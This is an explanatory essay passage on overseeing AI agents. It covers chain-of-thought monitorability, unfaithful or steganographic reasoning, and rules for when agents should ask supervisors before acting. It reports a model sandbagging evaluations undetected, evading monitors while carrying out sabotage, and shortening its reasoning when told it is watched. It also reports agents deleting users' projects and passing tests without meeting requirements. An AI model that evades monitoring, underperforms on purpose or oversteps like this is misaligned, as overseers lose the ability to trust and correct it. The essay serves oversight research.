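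*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for relying on a model's written reasoning. The model must need the reasoning for complex work, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation the model actually performed. A monitor must also be able to spot harmful behaviour in the reasoning, and must do better with the reasoning than with the agent's actions alone.

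The third condition can fail in several ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to produce the text while doing a calculation that the text doesn't describe. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all of these. To look for hidden information, for instance, researchers can reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model's performance drops.

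Written reasoning became harder to rely on during 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

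Other developers shared OpenAI's concern. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic had raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Astra evaded monitoring mostly when testers had told it to, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also said that monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, if the monitoring had been running.

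*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which seeing a model's reasoning helped readers predict whether its answer was correct. How much it helped varied greatly with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could also see the original question.

Developers often have little of an agent's reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any, and the median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests the products were showing summaries. Companies have reason to withhold the full text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as independent evaluators and accredited researchers.

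### Looking inside the model

Reading a model's internal activity would come closest to reading a mode annunciator, because that activity controls what the model does. But engineers chose and named the autopilot's modes, while a model's internal activity consists of unlabeled patterns that form during training. Researchers have to work out what a pattern means, then show that it means the same thing in a new situation.

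OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that developers needed ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning. Davies and Bearman don't assume that any other method can yet give comparable insight, and warn that monitoring could collapse if models stop reasoning in text before such a method exists. So in late 2026, examining internal activity is the least proven of the three checks, though it may become the most valuable if written reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor. For now, supervisors have the most reason to trust the log for what an agent did, and should treat its written reasoning as a useful but incomplete guide to why.

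### Agents that ask rarely

Even a perfect log is of little use to someone with no time to read it. Foster argues that one person can't follow hundreds of agents that run continuously, so each agent needs rules for when to stop and ask. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom wanted to be less involved even with a single agent. One said that watching every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Another thought that people would never need to look at the code if they took full responsibility for the tests.

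The old argument that automation should be barely noticed has some merit for AI agents. A developer who must approve every command gets less done and may not be any safer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

Foster says that rules for asking should weigh the cost of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent go ahead. A simple version, which also allows for the supervisor's attention, is that an agent should ask if:

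chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake × chance that the supervisor would catch it > cost of the interruption

In an invented example, an agent is about to delete some old files, and there is a 1% chance that they include work that would take 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to redo. Asking the developer first takes five minutes of their time. If the developer would catch nine in ten such mistakes, asking saves about 22 minutes of rework on average, so the agent should ask. If the developer approves nearly everything and would catch only one in ten, asking saves about two minutes, which doesn't justify the interruption.

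An agent that asks less often should help the developer stay attentive to each request. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that a supervisor whom the agent rarely consults is also badly prepared to answer. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice and know less about the current situation as the machine does more, yet are left with the hardest problems. A developer whose agent asks its first question after three hours may have to judge a plan that has changed several times and involves code the developer has never read.

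Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. Another objection is that better logs and explanations might solve the problem. They reply that people still have to be able to use these, and they think heavy use of AI weakens the skills required.

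The remaining objection is that better-behaved agents won't need much supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra give the objection some support. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI cautions in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

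Mitchell and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies of older automation, research on people who used AI for other work, such as writing essays, and developers' accounts of their own experience. They don't report an experiment that followed supervisors of AI agents over months to see whether their judgement got worse. Their proposed remedies are sensible but need testing too. For example, an agent could present related changes together for review, or ask for the developer's own view before giving its recommendation. Employers could plant errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and have developers regularly do some of the work without AI.

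A developer has one advantage over a pilot because a coding agent can usually wait for an answer. If the agent asks before doing anything irreversible, an unprepared developer can spend 20 minutes reading before answering. Irreversible actions seem uncommon. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 355,942 actions and found 1,148 that matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. That is about one for every five sessions, so an agent could ask about each of them without interrupting the developer too often.

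A rule like this could have prevented one of the losses Yan describes, in which an agent failed to move some folders and then permanently deleted the originals, destroying five projects. It would not have saved the file whose corruption spread to the backups, because the agent damaged that file with an ordinary edit. It also wouldn't catch changes like those in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, where the software passes all its tests but no longer does what its documentation describes. To find such a change, someone has to compare the finished work with the original requirements, and can't rely on the agent's report to know where to look.
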